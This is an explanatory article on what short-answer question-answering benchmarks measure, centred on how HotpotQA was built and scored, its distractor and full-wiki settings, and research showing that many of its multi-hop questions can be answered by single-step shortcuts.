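# What Short-Answer Question-Answering Benchmarks Measure and What They Miss

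## What a short-answer benchmark is and what its score is taken to show

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a set of problems and a scoring rule that many research groups use to compare their systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) adds to this definition that the problems and the rule represent a task, or a set of abilities, that researchers care about. In a short-answer benchmark, the accepted answer to every question is a letter, a number, a name or a brief phrase. Many claims about how well language models (programs that learn from large amounts of text to produce new text) know facts, reason and search the web are based on scores from these tests.

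HotpotQA (Yang, Qi et al., 2018), a benchmark built from Wikipedia, is a typical case. One of its questions asks for the earlier band of the member of Mother Love Bone who died shortly before the album *Apple* came out. In one version of the test, the model receives ten paragraphs along with the question. A paragraph about Mother Love Bone gives the musician's name, Andrew Wood, and another, about the album *Return to Olympus*, connects Wood with the band Malfunkshun. The model replies with a few words, and a program compares them with the reference answer, or gold answer, which is "Malfunkshun". The model's score is its average mark over 7,405 such questions.

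Every short-answer benchmark has six parts in some form: the question, the material that comes with it, the answer format, the marking rule, the average score, and the claim that someone makes based on the score. In HotpotQA, the claim is about multi-hop reasoning. A multi-hop question is meant to require facts from two or more documents, combined in steps. In this example, the steps go from the death to the name, and from the name to the earlier band.

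### Three answer formats

In SQuAD, the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a model answers each question by copying a phrase from a passage. One passage describes precipitation as falling "under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the gold answer is "gravity". Crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online) wrote the questions and highlighted the shortest stretch of the passage that answered each one. The model gets no list of candidates, so any stretch of the passage is a possible answer.

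In some benchmarks, the model chooses among options. The best-known example is MMLU, introduced in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), with questions drawn from practice exams and course material. One of its high-school mathematics questions reads "How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100?" and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23; the right option is 76. In the original experiments, GPT-3 did not have to write out a solution. The researchers showed it up to five questions with their answers, then the new question, and ended the prompt with "Answer:". They took whichever of the letters A to D the model gave the highest probability as its choice.

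In the remaining format, the model has to produce a short answer with no text to copy from and no options to choose from. SimpleQA, introduced by Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, has questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). The wording of each question has to allow only one answer, because nothing else narrows it down. The instructions to SimpleQA's question writers ruled out asking where Barack and Michelle Obama met, since both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be right. The writer had to ask which city or which company.

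In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) distinguish question formats by what the model has to do. A model that picks an option has to tell a correct answer from incorrect ones, while a model that sees only the question has to generate a correct answer.

### The main benchmarks in order

The short-answer tests that researchers cite most often span about nine years.

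- **2016, SQuAD:** 107,785 questions about paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles.
- **2017, TriviaQA:** about 96,000 questions that Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, took from trivia and quiz-league websites, looking for documents with the answers only afterwards.
- **2018, HotpotQA:** about 113,000 questions, most of which need two Wikipedia paragraphs by design.
- **2019, Natural Questions:** real Google queries, each of which Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, in *Natural Questions*, paired with a whole Wikipedia page.
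- **2020, MMLU:** 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law.
- **2024, GPQA:** 448 four-option questions that specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be "Google-proof", as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes them.
- **2024, SimpleQA:** 4,326 short factual questions, each of which at least one of four OpenAI model responses got wrong during writing.
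- **2025, BrowseComp:** 1,266 questions for systems that browse the web, with answers that are hard to find and, according to *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025), easy to verify.

Rising scores explain much of this sequence. Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU after models had reached roughly human scores on two earlier language tests within about a year of each test's release. By 2024, Wei and colleagues considered TriviaQA and Natural Questions too easy for current models, and wrote SimpleQA so that GPT-4 models would fail. Researchers also revise existing benchmarks. For *SimpleQA Verified*, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) removed duplicates from SimpleQA, corrected labels and balanced the topics, leaving 1,000 questions.

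### What the model has in front of it

In SQuAD, the model gets one paragraph that contains the answer. Natural Questions supplies an entire Wikipedia page, which may not contain the answer. TriviaQA's documents average 2,895 words, and a model may get several for one question. In all three, the text the model reads is selected in advance.

When no one has supplied the relevant passage, the system must first do retrieval, which means searching a collection for documents that may help answer the question. In *DrQA*, the system in *Reading Wikipedia to Answer Open-Domain Questions* (2017), the Document Retriever finds Wikipedia articles that look relevant, and the Document Reader looks for the answer in them. This separation made it possible to test retrieval by itself, by counting how often the answer text appeared in at least one of the top five articles. In the harder version of HotpotQA,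 the model has to find its paragraphs among the openings of all Wikipedia articles. BrowseComp extends the search to the web.

In a closed-book test, the model has no documents and no search. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters of a Language Model?* (2020) compares this to taking an exam without the open book that a system with search would have. The model has only what training left in its parameters, the numerical values that make up the model. Closed-book accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly under these conditions. SimpleQA was designed for closed-book use, and MMLU is close to it, although the model is shown the answer options.

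The same questions can be asked with or without a supporting passage, and the results differ a great deal. *NanoKnow* (2026) compares the two for a family of small models, on questions from SQuAD and Natural Questions. Larger models did better closed-book because they had memorised more of their training text. Every model improved sharply when the researchers added a passage that contained the answer, though the relative gain was smaller for larger models. On SQuAD, the models did better with the paragraph the question came from than with a passage from their training data that also contained the answer. The paper likens the training passage to a textbook and the original paragraph to an answer booklet.

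### Marking and averaging

Two marking rules are the most common when the answer is a phrase, and both took their present form in SQuAD. Before applying either rule, a program normalises the response and the gold answer by ignoring case and removing punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the".

Exact match, or EM, is 1 if the two strings are then identical and 0 otherwise. Token F1 gives partial credit for words in common. It combines two fractions:

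- precision = shared words ÷ words in the response
- recall = shared words ÷ words in the gold answer
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The last line is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either fraction is low. Suppose a model answers the HotpotQA question above with "the band Malfunkshun". Normalising removes "the" and leaves "band malfunkshun", which shares one word with the gold answer, "malfunkshun". Precision is therefore 1/2, recall is 1/1, and F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, while EM is 0.

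A response can also be shorter than the gold answer. Some of SQuAD's human answerers disagreed in this way, for example giving "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". If the longer phrase is the gold answer and the response is the shorter one, precision is 1 and recall is 2/4, so F1 is again 0.67 and EM is again 0. To allow for such differences, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers to each question in the development and test sets, and a response gets its highest score against any of them. TriviaQA also accepts the alternative names that Wikipedia lists for a person or thing. Multiple-choice tests don't need these allowances because the program only compares letters. In SimpleQA, another language model compares the response with the gold answer.

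The benchmark score is the mean of the marks, usually given as a percentage. An EM of 40% means that 40 of every 100 responses matched. The score is hard to interpret by itself, so benchmark publishers usually report a guessing score and a human score for comparison.

| Benchmark and measure | Random guessing | A system at release | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD, EM | 1.3% | 40.4% | 77.0% |
| TriviaQA (Wikipedia documents), EM | 12.7% | 40.3% | 79.7% |
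| MMLU, accuracy | 25% | 48.9% | 34.5% (crowdworkers); about 90% (experts, estimated) |
| GPQA, accuracy | 25% | 39% (GPT-4, on the hardest 198 questions) | 34% (specialists in other fields, with web access); 65% (specialists in the field) |

GPQA is interesting largely because people from outside a question's field scored only nine points above chance on it. They could search the whole web and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

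### Why the answers are short

Short answers are easier to mark than essays. Hendrycks and colleagues considered testing the text that models write, but chose multiple choice because it was simple to mark, whereas written text is notoriously hard to evaluate and has no standard measure. Rajpurkar and colleagues gave a similar reason for having models copy phrases from the passage. Wei and colleagues explicitly acknowledged that asking questions with one short answer makes the test narrower, but avoids having to check the dozens of factual claims that a long response may contain.

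The first advantage is that short answers are cheap to score, because a program can compare strings or letters in a very large number of responses without a human marker. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses an archived public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, which recorded whether each model answered each question correctly. After cleaning, the analysis covers 4,272 models and 13,232 MMLU questions, or more than 56 million model-question pairs, which is too many for a panel of readers to mark.

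Marks of this kind are also repeatable. Two laboratories that run the same comparison on the same response get the same mark, so they can compare models without disputing the marking. If the questions are good, there is little to dispute in the answer key either. For SimpleQA, a second person answered every question without seeing the first person's answer, and the question was kept only if the two agreed. When a third person later answered a random 1,000 of the questions, the researchers found real faults in about 3% of them, such as ambiguous wording or reputable sources that contradicted each other.

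*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. It found that 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the marking and 40.7% used only exact matching. Only 13.0% used any human ratings.

Short answers are now also used to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a reward, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) surveys how this method is used for systems that search the web over many steps and then give either a concise answer or a cited report. The reward must be easy to compute, stable and objective, and EM or F1 against a gold answer meets these requirements. Training this way needs only questions and their answers, so nobody has to write out an expert's search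 for the model to imitate.

### From the score to the claim

People run HotpotQA because its score is supposed to indicate an ability, which cannot be measured directly the way a person's height can. Social scientists call such a quantity a construct, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies the word to the capabilities of language models. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures.

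A test can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Suppose a school tests its pupils' arithmetic with word problems in English, which half of them can barely read. Two teachers mark the papers and agree on every one, and the pupils get nearly the same marks when they retake the test a week later. The test is reliable, but for half the pupils it measures how well they read English. Better marking would not help, because the fault lies in the choice of questions.

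Bean and colleagues describe the steps that lead from an ability to a claim about a language model. A benchmark's builders start with a phenomenon, which is the ability they want to measure, turn it into a task, and choose a metric. Somebody then interprets the result. Construct validity depends on every step. Bean and colleagues give the example of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems with a short response, and the metric is exact match.

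Nobody can observe the construct itself, so the evidence for validity has to be indirect. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical skill, a model that scores above average on one should tend to score above average on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores should also correlate more strongly between tests of the same ability than between tests of different abilities, which is called discriminant validity. Other evidence comes from checking whether the questions cover the important parts of the ability, or whether the score predicts later performance.

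Benchmark builders differ considerably in how much they claim a score shows. Wei and colleagues claim only that SimpleQA measures factual accuracy on short questions with one verifiable answer, and they leave open whether a model that does well would also get its facts right in a long response. Hendrycks and colleagues say that high accuracy on MMLU requires "extensive world knowledge and problem solving ability". Yang and colleagues describe question answering as a "quantifiable and objective" way to test the reasoning ability of intelligent systems, and they designed HotpotQA's questions to require reasoning across documents.

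## How HotpotQA was built and scored

Yang and colleagues wanted multi-hop questions written by people in ordinary language, with a record of the sentences that justify each answer. In pilot studies, they gave crowd workers arbitrary sets of paragraphs, but for most sets the workers could not come up with a meaningful multi-hop question. The team therefore put much of the design effort into choosing which two paragraphs each worker would see.

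### Choosing the paragraphs

The researchers took a copy of English Wikipedia from 1 October 2017 and extracted the links in the first paragraph of every article. These links form a directed graph, in which article *a* points to article *b* if the first paragraph of *a* links to *b*. A link often marks a relation between two subjects, and first paragraphs contain many facts that a person might ask about.

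One of the paper's examples is "when was the singer and songwriter of Radiohead born?" The reader must first identify the singer as Thom Yorke and then find his birthday. Yorke is the bridge entity, the unnamed person or thing that links the two facts. When article *a* links to article *b*, the subject of *b* can usually fill this role.

Some pages make poor bridges. Many articles link to countries without having much in common, and workers struggled to ask sensible questions about technical subjects such as the IPv4 protocol. The researchers therefore restricted *b* to pages they had curated by hand. They went through Wikipedia's lists of popular pages, tried out sample pairs, and kept 591 categories in which a pair often allowed a multi-hop question. A program then picked a random curated page and a random link to it. Because of this curation, HotpotQA's questions lean towards well-known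 subjects.

For the Mother Love Bone question, the worker saw the first paragraphs of the articles on *Return to Olympus* and Mother Love Bone. The album's paragraph mentions the band only when it introduces Andrew Wood as "later of Mother Love Bone". The worker wrote a question that requires identifying Wood, so the bridge entity is Wood, not the band. The graph only supplied two paragraphs with something in common, and the worker chose how to connect them.

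About a quarter of the time, the procedure called for a comparison question. The researchers curated 42 lists of similar things, such as the highest mountains on Earth, and showed workers two entries from the same list. A typical result is "Who has played for more NBA teams, Michael Jordan or Kobe Bryant?" Some comparison questions had to have a yes-or-no answer, because a question that asks the reader to choose between two entries can sometimes be answered from one article. A reader who knows only that Iron Maiden is British can answer "Is Iron Maiden or AC/DC from the UK?", but needs both articles to answer whether the two bands come from the same country.

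Finally, each worker marked the sentences that determined the answer, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts. In the Mother Love Bone example the two paragraphs have eight sentences, and the worker marked five:

- *Return to Olympus* is Malfunkshun's only album.
- It came out after Wood, the band's lead singer, had died.
- Mother Love Bone was a rock band that formed in Seattle in 1987.
- Wood was its frontman.
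- Wood died days before the planned release of *Apple*.

### Which questions went into the test sets

The workers wrote 112,779 valid questions. Before running any tests, Yang and colleagues sorted the questions by difficulty. They first looked for workers who had been writing one-step questions, reading roughly three to ten questions from each of the top contributors, who together had written more than 70% of the data. If an overwhelming share of a worker's sample needed only one of the two paragraphs, they put all of that worker's questions into a training set called train-easy, which holds 18,089 questions.

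The researchers used a model to sort the remaining 94,690 questions by difficulty. They split the questions into three parts, trained the model on two and tested it on the third, then repeated this until each part had been the test. The model answered 60% of the questions correctly and with high confidence, and these 56,814 became another training set, train-medium. The researchers randomly divided the other 37,876, the hard questions, into four sets: 15,661 for training, 7,405 for a public development set, and 7,405 for each of two test sets.

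A question could reach the development or test sets only if a particular 2018 model had answered it incorrectly or with low confidence. The paper's baseline has the same basic design as that model, so its scores come from questions on which a version of it had already done badly. It would have scored higher on a random sample of all the questions the workers wrote.

"Hard" also means hard for that model, and a hard question doesn't necessarily require more reasoning. Yang and colleagues judged by hand that 93.3% of train-medium questions were multi-hop, against 92.0% in the development set, but the mix of question types differed. Questions that identify an answer by several properties at once, such as "Which former member of the Pittsburgh Pirates was nicknamed 'The Cobra'?", made up 32% of train-medium and only 15% of the development set. In a sample of 100 development and test questions,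 the researchers put 42% in the same group as the Mother Love Bone question, where the reader has to identify the bridge entity before taking the second step. Another 27% were comparisons. They estimated that 6% could be answered from one paragraph, though later researchers found that many more can be answered in one step.

### The distractor and full-wiki settings

In the distractor setting, each question comes with ten paragraphs. Two are gold paragraphs, the ones the worker saw, and the other eight are distractor paragraphs, which the researchers found by searching Wikipedia with the question as the query. The search used tf-idf, which scores a paragraph by the words and word pairs it shares with the query and gives rare ones more weight, so the distractors tend to look relevant. A program shuffles the ten paragraphs before the system reads them. The context is short. *Locally Sound, Globally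 Insufficient* (2026) found a median of 897 words in a sample of 400 HotpotQA questions.

The full-wiki setting is harder because systems must search the openings of more than five million Wikipedia articles. HotpotQA's download notes define the opening as an article's first paragraph with more than 50 characters. The two settings have separate test sets because the ten paragraphs supplied with a distractor question include its gold paragraphs, which full-wiki systems are supposed to find themselves.

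For full-wiki questions, the baseline first filtered Wikipedia down to at most 5,000 paragraphs that shared words with the question, then used a tf-idf search to keep the best ten. The model trained in the distractor setting answered from those. It therefore read ten paragraphs in both settings, but in the full-wiki setting the gold paragraphs were not guaranteed to be among them.

All the scores below come from Yang and colleagues, in percent.

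| Who answered, and on what | Answer F1 | Supporting-facts F1 | Joint F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, distractor test set | 58.99 | 66.62 | 41.37 |
| Baseline, full-wiki test set | 34.40 | 40.69 | 17.85 |
| Baseline, distractor setting, 1,000-question sample | 68.99 | 74.67 | 52.37 |
| Crowd workers, same sample | 91.40 | 90.04 | 82.55 |

To get the human score of 91.40, the researchers had at least three more workers answer each of 1,000 questions from the development and test sets. They then treated the original worker's answer as the prediction and scored it against the new answer it matched best. Because the original worker had written the question with the two gold paragraphs in view, the score mostly shows how well people agree on an answer once they have the evidence, and doesn't measure how well a person could search Wikipedia.

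The fair comparison for 91.40 is 68.99, the baseline's score on the same sample, rather than the better-known 58.99. The gap is then about 22 points instead of 32. The baseline probably scored higher on the sample because each question there had several reference answers to match.

### Why bridge questions suffer most from search

Answer F1 on the development set was about 24 points lower in the full-wiki setting than in the distractor setting. Almost all of the drop came from bridge questions.

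| Question type | Distractor F1 | Full-wiki F1 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 59.09 | 30.42 | 28.67 |
| Comparison | 55.05 | 50.70 | 4.35 |

According to *More Context, Same Budget* (2026), the development set has 5,918 bridge questions and 1,487 comparison questions. Weighted by those counts, bridge questions account for roughly 23 of the 24 points.

A comparison question usually names both of the things it compares, so a search for its words can find both articles. A bridge question doesn't name the link between its two articles. The Mother Love Bone question, for example, doesn't mention "Andrew Wood", "Malfunkshun" or "Return to Olympus". The baseline searched only once, using the words of the question, so it could not read about Mother Love Bone, learn Wood's name and search again. Yang and colleagues attribute the lower full-wiki scores largely to this difficulty of retrieving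 both articles. On the test questions, their search ranked the gold paragraphs 314th on average. That figure understates the problem, because a gold paragraph that the filter had removed was counted as if it came just after the last candidate.

Lucky guesses may also raise scores on comparison questions. *Logic-Regularized Verifier Elicits Reasoning from LLMs* (2026) counts 458 development questions whose answer is "yes" or "no", which would be about three in ten of the comparison questions. A system with half the evidence, or none, can still guess those correctly about half the time.

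### Working out joint F1

The supporting facts have their own precision, recall and F1, with sentences in place of words. A system lists the sentences that it says support its answer. Precision is the share of those sentences that the worker also marked, and recall is the share of the worker's sentences that the system listed. Joint F1 then combines the two tasks by multiplying precision with precision and recall with recall:

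- joint precision = answer precision × supporting-facts precision
- joint recall = answer recall × supporting-facts recall
- joint F1 = 2 × joint precision × joint recall ÷ (joint precision + joint recall)

Suppose a system answers the example question with "the band Malfunkshun" and lists three of the five supporting sentences and no wrong ones. As before, answer precision is 0.5 and answer recall is 1. Supporting-facts precision is 1 and recall is 3/5, or 0.6. Joint precision is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and joint recall is 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. Joint F1 is 2 × 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 1.1, or 0.545.

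The joint F1 here is lower than both the answer F1 (0.667) and the supporting-facts F1 (0.75), but it is not their product, 0.50. *Compiled Memory* (2026) describes its joint F1 as the product of the two F1 scores, and a score calculated that way is not comparable with the official one. Joint EM is 1 only if the answer and the full set of supporting sentences are both exactly right. The official figures average these per-question scores over all questions, so the joint score can't be calculated from the answer and supporting-facts averages alone.

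### What the supporting-facts score adds

Two systems can answer questions about equally well but differ widely in how well they identify the supporting evidence. On the official HotpotQA leaderboard for the distractor setting, S2G-large has an answer F1 of 80.24 and RoBERTa-L Two-step Model has 80.36, but their joint F1 scores are 72.26 and 52.50. RoBERTa-L Two-step Model listed exactly the right supporting sentences for only 1.1% of questions.

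Supporting-facts F1 can also show a decline that answer F1 misses. *Compiled Memory* describes an attempt to improve a model's instructions by extracting lessons from its past work. In an early version, the lessons covered only how to reach the answer, and answer F1 rose while supporting-facts F1 fell. The researchers had to rewrite the procedure to take both into account. *XHotpotQA* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to questions that cross languages, reports a best answer F1 of 51.62 with a joint F1 of 40.49, and argues that the sentence labels help trace an error to the step that selects evidence.

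A system may find a valid chain of evidence that differs from the labeled one, as *XHotpotQA* points out, and still lose marks. Workers also disagreed about which sentences count as support. The original worker's full set of supporting sentences matched another worker's on 61.5% of questions, while their answers matched exactly on 83.6%. For instance, one of the five supporting sentences in the example says little more than that Mother Love Bone was a Seattle rock band, and a careful reader could leave it out.

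### Searching a small pool instead of Wikipedia

The official leaderboard received few new entries after mid-2023. In a June 2025 copy, the newest distractor entry dates from August 2023, and only two full-wiki entries date from 2024. The best distractor system had reached an answer F1 of 85.04 and the best full-wiki system 80.52, so the gap between the two settings, which reflects the difficulty of having to search, had shrunk from about 25 points to less than five.

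Many researchers who later used HotpotQA changed the search task. *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) tested a system in which a language model reads every passage in advance and turns its facts into a network of linked names and phrases. Doing this for five million passages would be very expensive, so the system searched only the 9,221 gold and distractor paragraphs that came with 1,000 questions from the development set. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) built a pool of 9,811 passages the same way, and *SAG* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reused that pool. *The Reasoning Bottleneck in Graph-RAG* (Zarrinkia, Srinivasan and Thomo, 2026) pooled the paragraphs of 500 questions.

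*HippoRAG* credits the pooling method to an earlier system, IRCoT. But the IRCoT paper, *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), pooled paragraphs only for two other benchmarks, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, which had no corpus to search. For HotpotQA, it used the existing full Wikipedia corpus.

A pool of 9,811 passages is about 530 times smaller than the full-wiki corpus, and its contents differ too. About one passage in five is a gold paragraph for some question, because each question contributes two gold paragraphs and eight distractors. If a tf-idf search of all Wikipedia ranks a gold paragraph 300th, which is close to the baseline's average, nearly all of the 299 paragraphs above it are missing from the pool. The exceptions are the question's own eight distractors and a few paragraphs from other questions. The same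 search method might therefore rank the gold paragraph about tenth in the pool.

Two experiments held the questions fixed and varied only the size of the pool. In *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (2026), a search model ranked the correct passage first for 69% of 143 questions when it had ten passages to choose from, and for 27% when it had 2,489. With the larger pool, it ranked the correct passage in the top ten for 55% of questions. *EGT-KG* (2026) increased the pool from 10 paragraphs to 1,977 for 200 questions. Plain retrieval lost 34.8% of its answer F1 and a graph-based method lost 8.6%, so plain retrieval scored higher with the small pool but lower with the large one. Both samples are small, and neither pool is close to five million paragraphs, so these results don't show how much a 2026 system would lose on the real full-wiki task.

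Small pools also leave little room for the strongest systems to differ in score. In tests by Wu and colleagues, an off-the-shelf search model placed 95.25% of the gold passages in its top five on HotpotQA, and their own system placed 96.50%.

The names papers give their settings can mislead. *AB-RAG* (2026) uses "open" for a pool of 4,963 passages, *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* uses "FullWiki" for 2,489 passages, and *Finding the Right Balance* (2026) uses "fullwiki" for a task in which an earlier search has already cut the candidates to between 80 and 120 per question. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026), by contrast, state clearly in *CMT-RAG* that they merged the paragraphs supplied with each question and did not use the official full-wiki setting. Some papers do search the whole corpus. *More Context, Same Budget* does so for all 7,405 development questions, and *State-Centric Decision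 Process* (2026) searches about 5.2 million article openings.

Selecting the questions can also make the task easier. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) keeps only questions whose gold articles all appear in the top 50 results of a standard word-matching search, then samples 1,000 of them. This filter suits the paper's purpose, which is to study how a system behaves when search can find the evidence, but it removes the questions that make full-wiki hard.

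Most of these newer papers leave out the supporting-facts score. Among nine papers from 2024 to 2026 that mark answers on HotpotQA or a version of it, only *XHotpotQA* and *Compiled Memory* report a joint score. The two papers by Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, and those by Wu, Zhou and Zarrinkia and their respective colleagues, mark the answers and in most cases add a measure of retrieval. *CheckRLM* (2026) uses answer F1 and EM, and *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses a judge model, which grades responses, to decide whether each answer is correct. Nine papers are too few to give a rate for the whole field. Researchers can leave out the supporting-facts score because the official test answers are not public, so they mark their own results on the development set and can choose which measures to use.

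Retrieval recall, the share of gold passages that the search returned, is the usual substitute for the missing supporting-facts score. It measures what the search gave the model rather than the evidence the system presented for its answer. Zarrinkia and colleagues found that the gold answer appeared in the retrieved text for 90.8% of their HotpotQA questions, but without extra help the larger of their two models answered only 78.0% correctly, and the smaller one 67.0%.

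## Why questions written for two steps can often be answered in one

Yang and colleagues read a sample of 100 HotpotQA questions and judged that 6% could be answered from one paragraph. Other researchers reported much higher figures in 2019 because they considered both the question's wording and the ten paragraphs that come with it.

*Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a question that asks for the former name of the animal whose habitat is protected by the Réserve Naturelle Lomako Yokokala, a nature reserve in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Of the ten paragraphs supplied with the question, one says that the reserve protects bonobos, and another says that people used to call the bonobo the pygmy chimpanzee. The question's writer expected the reader to use both. But only one of the ten paragraphs describes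 an animal, so a reader can go straight to it, look for a former name, and answer correctly without finding out what lives in the reserve.

This is a shortcut, a way to reach the gold answer without the intended reasoning. If some of the other paragraphs had described apes with former names, the question would have needed both steps. How much reasoning a question requires therefore depends partly on the evidence supplied with it.

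### A model that reads one paragraph at a time

To find out how common such questions are, Min and colleagues built a model that could not combine information from different paragraphs. The model, based on the 2018 language model BERT, read the question with each of the ten paragraphs separately. For each paragraph, it proposed an answer and scored how likely the paragraph was to contain no answer. It then returned the answer from the paragraph with the lowest "no answer" score.

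The model scored 67.08 F1 on the development set in HotpotQA's distractor setting. The best system in the researchers' March 2019 comparison scored 69.76 on the test set. HotpotQA's own baseline, which could read all ten paragraphs together, scored 58.99.

A one-paragraph reader sometimes guesses correctly between two or three plausible answers, so an F1 of 67 doesn't mean that 67% of the questions need only one step. Min and colleagues therefore also gave 200 bridge questions to graduate students in language processing. One group saw all ten paragraphs and scored 87.37 F1. Another group saw nine, without the gold paragraph that leads to the bridge entity, and still scored 82.06.

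The researchers then sorted 100 bridge questions by hand:

- **27 needed two steps.** One asks for the city of the university where Ralph Hefferline taught psychology, and the paragraphs mention several universities.
- **35 had weak distractor paragraphs.** One asks which government position the actress who played Corliss Archer held. Only one actress in the ten paragraphs held a government position, so the reader can ignore the role.
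- **26 had redundant evidence.** One asks for the founder of Kaiser Ventures and adds that he became known as the father of modern American shipbuilding. The company had one founder, so the description adds nothing.
- **8 were single-step questions,** such as the release date of an album by the band Poison.

The remaining four had wrong or ambiguous gold answers. Better distractor paragraphs could fix the 35 questions in the second group, but not the 34 that have redundant evidence or need only one step.

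The students' loss of only five points looks small if 27% of bridge questions need two steps. The samples differed, but the students probably also got some two-step questions right by picking the likeliest candidate or using what they already knew.

Much of the model's score came from matching the type of answer the question asked for. The researchers cut every question to five words, starting from the question word, which would turn the Lomako question into "What is the former name". The model's F1 fell by only 15 points, to 52.13.

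Comparison questions were harder to answer from one paragraph. The one-paragraph model scored 54.46, close to chance for a choice between two, on questions such as "Who was born first, Arthur Conan Doyle or Penelope Lively?", which made up 45% of the comparison questions. It scored 56.16 on another 36%, which might need both paragraphs depending on the context, and 70.54 on the 17% that one paragraph could settle, such as which of two writers was from England.

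The model also did badly when it had to search all of Wikipedia, scoring 38.40 with ten retrieved paragraphs. This was largely because retrieval missed the gold paragraphs, as it had for HotpotQA's own baseline. With 500 retrieved paragraphs, the model scored 39.12. When the researchers added the two gold paragraphs to those 500, the score rose to 53.12, so a one-step reader could still get more than half the marks with hundreds of distractor paragraphs present.

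### Do models that read everything take the shortcut?

Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, restricted their model further by having it score each sentence without seeing the others and pick the one most likely to contain the answer. It chose correctly for 57.2% of HotpotQA questions, compared with 5.4% for a random choice. On WikiHop, an earlier multi-hop benchmark, the figures were 66.1% and 6.5%.

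One of the paper's example questions asks where the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office. Readers are meant to link the family to the Oberoi Group, then the group to Delhi. But one sentence calls the Oberoi Group "a hotel company with its head office in Delhi", which repeats most of the question, so a reader can find the answer without the first step. The 57.2% probably overstates the share of questions that a one-sentence reader could answer, because finding the right sentence is easier than finding the answer in it, and some sentences contain several plausible answers.

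These restricted models show that shortcuts exist, but not whether a model that can read all ten paragraphs uses them. Jiang and Bansal (2019) tested this in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*. They first checked 50 bridge questions by hand and found a shortcut in 26. They then added documents in which the shortcut led to a wrong answer.

One question asks, in effect, for the headquarters of the company that employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer. The company is Tata Consultancy Services, and the answer is Mumbai. No distractor paragraph mentions a headquarters, so a reader can find Mumbai by looking for that word. Jiang and Bansal made a new distractor by copying the company's paragraph, changing "Mumbai" to "Delhi", and replacing the company's name with a randomly chosen title, "Valencia Street Circuit". Mumbai is still the only right answer, because nothing connects Warrier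 to the invented company. But a model that looks only for a headquarters now finds two cities.

The random titles could have revealed which documents were planted, since they appeared nowhere else in the context. To prevent this, the researchers also added a real document with the same title. Each added document replaced a distractor paragraph, so the total stayed at ten. In a check of 50 altered examples, no planted document contradicted the original answer.

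Adding four planted documents for each paragraph that held the answer lowered a strong model's exact-match (EM) score from 42.32 to 26.67. On the questions it newly got wrong, 96.3% of its answers overlapped a planted document. Part of the drop came from unfamiliar material, because the same model reached 37.65 after training on examples with planted documents. Training it to mark the supporting sentences also helped. That version dropped only from 43.12 to 34.00, and reached 44.65 after the same training on planted documents.

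Some questions cannot be fixed by adding misleading documents. One asks who produced the film that was Jennifer Kent's debut as a director. A single paragraph about *The Babadook* says that it was Kent's debut and names the producers, so any document that misled a one-step reader would also contradict the true answer.

### Measuring disconnected reasoning

*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) presents a test for disconnected reasoning ("DiRe"), which means getting the answer by looking at pieces of the evidence separately, without using one piece to choose another. The test can be run on any model, provided that someone has marked the supporting paragraphs.

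One example question asks which country became independent in the year the Cold War started. One paragraph dates the start of the Cold War to 1947, and another gives 1947 as the year of India's independence. If no other paragraph mentions a country's independence, a model can answer "India" without knowing when the Cold War started.

The test has three steps:

1. Remove the first supporting paragraph, ask the question, and record the model's answer and its confidence.
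2. Put that paragraph back, remove the second one, and ask again.
3. Take the more confident of the two answers and mark it against the gold answer.

If this answer is right, the model found it without seeing both facts at once. The question then counts towards disconnected reasoning, but only to the extent that the model also answered the ordinary version correctly. When a question has more than two supporting paragraphs, the test uses the highest score from all the ways of dividing them into two groups.

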